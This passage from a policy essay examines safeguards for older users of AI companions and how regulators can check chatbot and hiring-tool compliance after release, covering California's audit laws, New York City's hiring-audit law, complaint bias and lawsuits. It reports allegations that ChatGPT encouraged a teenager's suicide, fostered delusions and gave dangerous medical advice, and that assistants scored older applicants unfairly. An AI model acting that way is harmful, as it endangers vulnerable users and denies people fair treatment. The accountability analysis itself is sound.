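The age clause performs worst here because most of the older users it covers are not at risk, and it misses the younger people who make up most of those who are. It would work better for an AI companion sold only to dementia wards, where nearly every user needs protection. The 70% figure for the behaviour clause overstates its protection because it includes people the software detects only after they have left for the station.

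A drafter can combine the clauses by matching each response to how certain the operator is. An operator who sees signs of confusion could respond with something brief and harmless, such as a plain message that the cousin in Naples is AI. Ruth would lose a few seconds and then carry on with her Italian. Telling a relative what someone has been saying to a chatbot is much more intrusive, so it should normally require the user's advance permission. Operators could offer these settings to older users without requiring them to accept.

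American stockbrokers already work in a similar way. They must make a reasonable effort to get a trusted contact's name from each individual customer, but a customer who refuses can still open an account. Brokers may also temporarily hold a payment if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or over, or a younger adult who can't protect their own interests. This covers both Dana and Frank, and Ruth keeps control of her money unless the broker has a specific reason to suspect exploitation.

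Even a contact the user has chosen can be the wrong person to tell. If Ruth's son is stealing from her and she asks a chatbot why her savings have shrunk, an alert to him would warn him that she has noticed. She should be able to name someone outside the family, change the name without telling the previous contact, and exclude particular subjects from alerts.

Frank could have made his choice at 70, while he still understood the risk, and asked the operator to wait seven days before obeying any later request to turn personas back on. It is hard to say whether the operator should hold him to that, because the younger Frank understood the danger better but the older Frank is the one who will lose Amy. A week's delay would give his family time to talk to him without letting them decide for him. It would also annoy Ruth if she had turned off personas after a scam and now wanted her cousin persona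 back for Tuesday's lesson.

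## Checking compliance and correcting harm after release

Suppose a law limits how far the staffing agency's assistant may score older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. The agency could break that law without knowing it, because an update from the developer can widen the gap overnight, and rejected applicants never see their scores. A regulator therefore needs several chances to catch a failure:

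| Step | Who acts | What they need to see | What a failure looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Developer and operator | Test results for each group and the exact version tested | The product is on sale, but its safety documents describe an older version |
| Independent audit | Auditor | The system, the test records and a sample of real use | Every published audit is favourable |
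| Incident report | Operator | The conversation, the version and the injury | Journalists learn of an injury before the regulator does |
| Complaint | Users, applicants and relatives | A form or phone line that reaches the right office | A widely used product draws almost no complaints |
| Investigation | Regulator or prosecutor | Internal records, with the power to demand them | Officials close cases without testing the system |
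| Penalty or correction | Regulator or court | Who was harmed, and whether the repair works | The company pays, but the same test still fails |
| Retest after an update | Operator, then auditor | Old and new results on the same questions | Answers change, but the published results don't |

### Evidence before release

Adam's Law, California's law on children and companion chatbots, doesn't require operators to file their risk assessments with the state. The public gets only a "high-level description" of the protections. Operators must start writing the assessments 18 months before the first audits are due, so an assessment could go that long without anyone outside the company reading it, unless a prosecutor demands it.

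If the regulator holds a dated copy of the operator's assessment, the operator can't rewrite it after an accident. Officials wouldn't have to read every filing. Checking one in ten at random would give them a 41% chance of catching an operator that filed five worthless assessments in a row.

### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check whether an operator's reports are accurate. Suppose an operator reports that its chatbot fails 1% of its safety questions. The auditor reruns 300 of them and finds 12 failures instead of about three, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But an audit can't show that harmful answers never occur, and it can't determine whether a two-point gap in failure rates between age groups is fair unless the law sets a limit.

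An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who only questions the chatbot can measure its answers but can't see which failed tests the operator left out of its report. Documents let the auditor check the operator's procedures, but not how the chatbot behaves. A good audit needs access to the chatbot and the documents, along with the operator's instructions to the model and a sample of real conversations that the auditor, not the operator, selects.

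California's new rules mostly concern procedures. AB 1405, a law on AI auditors that took its final form in September 2026, defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). A draft of SB 813, which California passed at the same time, instead described an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum safety requirements. Under the final wording, an operator could have an excellent procedure for testing a chatbot's replies about self-harm while the chatbot still gives too many bad replies.

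Under the version of Adam's Law published by CalMatters, auditors must get all the documents they reasonably need, but they have no express right to run their own tests, and the operator may restrict copying and note-taking. AB 1405 partly offsets these limits by requiring auditors to disclose any material gap in their access. The full report goes to the operator, and the attorney general automatically receives only a summary, which the operator submits. The attorney general may demand the full report "for cause", but this may require grounds for suspicion, and the full report is the document most likely to provide them.

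### Who pays the auditor

California lets the audited company pay its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. To limit this conflict of interest, AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work, assigning anyone who held a responsible role in the audited work at the company during the past 12 months, or looking for a job with the company during the audit. A 2025 draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but under the final law they could apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

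AB 1405's detailed independence rules apply to registered auditors, but the state has until January 1, 2029, to open the register, and the first audits under Adam's Law are due by the same day. Unless the register opens early, companies could get those audits from people AB 1405's rules don't yet cover, although Adam's Law itself still requires the auditor to be independent.

SB 813 sets up a separate, voluntary scheme in which the state designates expert organisations to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a flexible framework that takes effect on January 1. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban fees that depend on the result, though they would probably breach its general rule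 on independence.

A stronger system would have the regulator assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on operators, so that auditors would gain nothing by pleasing the company. But the state would need staff to run it, and even a register is expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of the register scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

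### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American officials commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer, but the city's law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require figures on age, so an audit may not show how the tool treats older applicants.

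In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers found no audits from employment agencies.

These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. It covers a tool that assists a recruiter only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders couldn't check these answers because they couldn't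 see how the employers made their decisions.

Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose publishing a bad result carries a one in five chance of a $2 million lawsuit. The expected cost is then $400,000, while hiding the result has an expected cost of about $5,500 if the chance of a full year's maximum fine is one in 100. Withholding of bad results may help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

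*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found less favourable results. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. (One audit contains many ratios, so this doesn't contradict the earlier count.) But 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being checked, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, the share was 28%.

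Some audits contained almost no evidence. In at least one, the auditor had invented applicants' scores with a random-number function. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the tool alone would miss any bias that recruiters add when they use it.

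### Incident reports

An operator is often the first to know that its chatbot may have harmed someone. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, Adam's Law requires it to notify a parent where practicable and to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The law doesn't require the operator to tell the state. Outsiders can report incidents to the operator, and the attorney general must open a public channel for complaints by January 2028.

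Requiring operators to notify the regulator would help officials see patterns across companies. If ten operators each have one similar case, each may treat its own as an isolated accident, but a regulator with all ten reports can ask whether the same underlying model caused them.

A high incident count can simply reflect more checking. An operator that reviews 10,000 conversations a week will find more incidents than one that reviews 100. The law should therefore punish operators for failing to report incidents, not for reporting many. If it punished high counts, operators would learn to stop looking for incidents.

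### Why complaint counts mislead

A complaint system fails if complaints never reach anyone who can act on them. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested New York City's 311 phone line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools were misdirected, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

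Even a working phone line can mislead a regulator about which group needs help:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 100 | 200 |
| Share who complain | 20% | 5% |
| Complaints | 20 | 10 |

Suppose group A suffers 100 cases of harm and reports 20% of them, while group B suffers 200 and reports 5%. The regulator receives 20 complaints from group A and 10 from group B. If it assigns investigators in proportion to complaints, two thirds of them will go to group A, although group B suffers twice as much harm. Officials could recover the true figures by dividing each group's complaints by its reporting rate, but they can't work out those rates from complaints alone.

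People in group B may not speak the language of the complaint form, may fear losing a service they depend on, or may not realise that anything went wrong. An older man who gets bad answers from a chatbot may blame himself for asking badly. Others may have stopped using the product.

Test purchases avoid this problem because officials pose as customers instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose each group has 10,000 conversations, so the harm rates are 1% for group A and 2% for group B. With 2,000 test conversations for each group, officials would expect about 20 harms in group A and 40 in group B, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. With only 200 each, they would expect two and four, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The tests must resemble what each group really asks, and the operator must not be able to recognise the testers.

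Outreach can find problems that testers didn't think of. A regulator could take complaints at libraries and senior centres, or pay community groups to help people file them. If outreach doubled group B's reporting rate to 10%, its complaints would rise from 10 to 20 without any increase in harm. Officials who didn't expect the rise might conclude that the product had become more harmful.

Researchers with access to real conversations can look for harms that neither users nor officials noticed. The operator should remove names, but conversations can identify people even without them, so approved researchers should work in a secure system. Few older people donated conversations to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, but a legal right of access could cover groups that seldom volunteer.

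### Investigations that look too little

The comptroller also checked how well New York City's enforcement agency had examined employers. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to DLA Piper, this was partly because the agency did not follow its own review procedure or consult the city's technology office. The comparison does not cover companies that published no audit.

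The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells audits under this law and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though its account of the 17 potential violations agrees with DLA Piper's.

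Anyone investigating a chatbot needs the conversation, the model version, the operator's instructions at the time and any earlier warnings. Some of this evidence can disappear within weeks if a company deletes records or withdraws a model, so an investigation should begin with an order to preserve it.

### Enforcement through existing law

Prosecutors and families are already using laws that don't mention AI. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named Adam's Law, died by suicide in 2025. His parents' suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies liability, and the allegations were still unproven in mid-September 2026 (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

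In a different case, a woman sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept such arguments, companies may have an incentive to monitor less, because knowing less could protect them from lawsuits. Requiring companies to monitor and keep records would weaken that incentive.

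On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share large identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. No court had tested the allegations when Bernard and Hendrix wrote, four days after the filing.

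CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena does not mean the agency has found that a company broke the law, and the investigation was still expanding at the end of October.

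Companies may want to use a good audit to defend themselves in cases like these. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified their system. Under the final text, an audit that meets the scheme's standards is relevant to such a claim but doesn't decide it (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This is a sensible compromise because it gives a careful company some credit but still lets an injured user show that the auditor missed something.

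### Penalties and corrections

A fine punishes the company but doesn't necessarily help the person it harmed. If an investigation shows that the agency's assistant unfairly lowered older applicants' scores, repairing it will protect only future applicants. To correct the harm fully, the agency would also have to rescore everyone from the affected period, tell those who should have made the shortlist, and offer them an interview where a job is still open. It can do this only if it has kept the résumés and scores.

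The regulator should then retest the assistant, using new questions as well as the ones that exposed the problem.

### Retesting after an update

Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment when an update "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. The update needs a new audit before release only if that assessment shows a greater risk to children. Otherwise, audits happen every two years. The operator decides both whether a change is material and whether it increases the risk, and it avoids paying for an extra audit by concluding that the risk hasn't grown. If it releases an update every two months, about a dozen versions may reach users between audits.

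Running a standard set of tests on each update would be much cheaper than an audit. The agency could keep 200 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's age and run them through each new version. If the average score gap within pairs rises from half a point to three points, the agency can postpone the update and call in an auditor. It should replace some of the pairs regularly.

But the agency can do this only if it knows the model has changed. Developers should therefore have to announce updates in advance and keep the previous version available for a few months. If an older applicant complains in June about a score from March and the March version no longer exists, the agency can't rerun her résumé to find out what went wrong.
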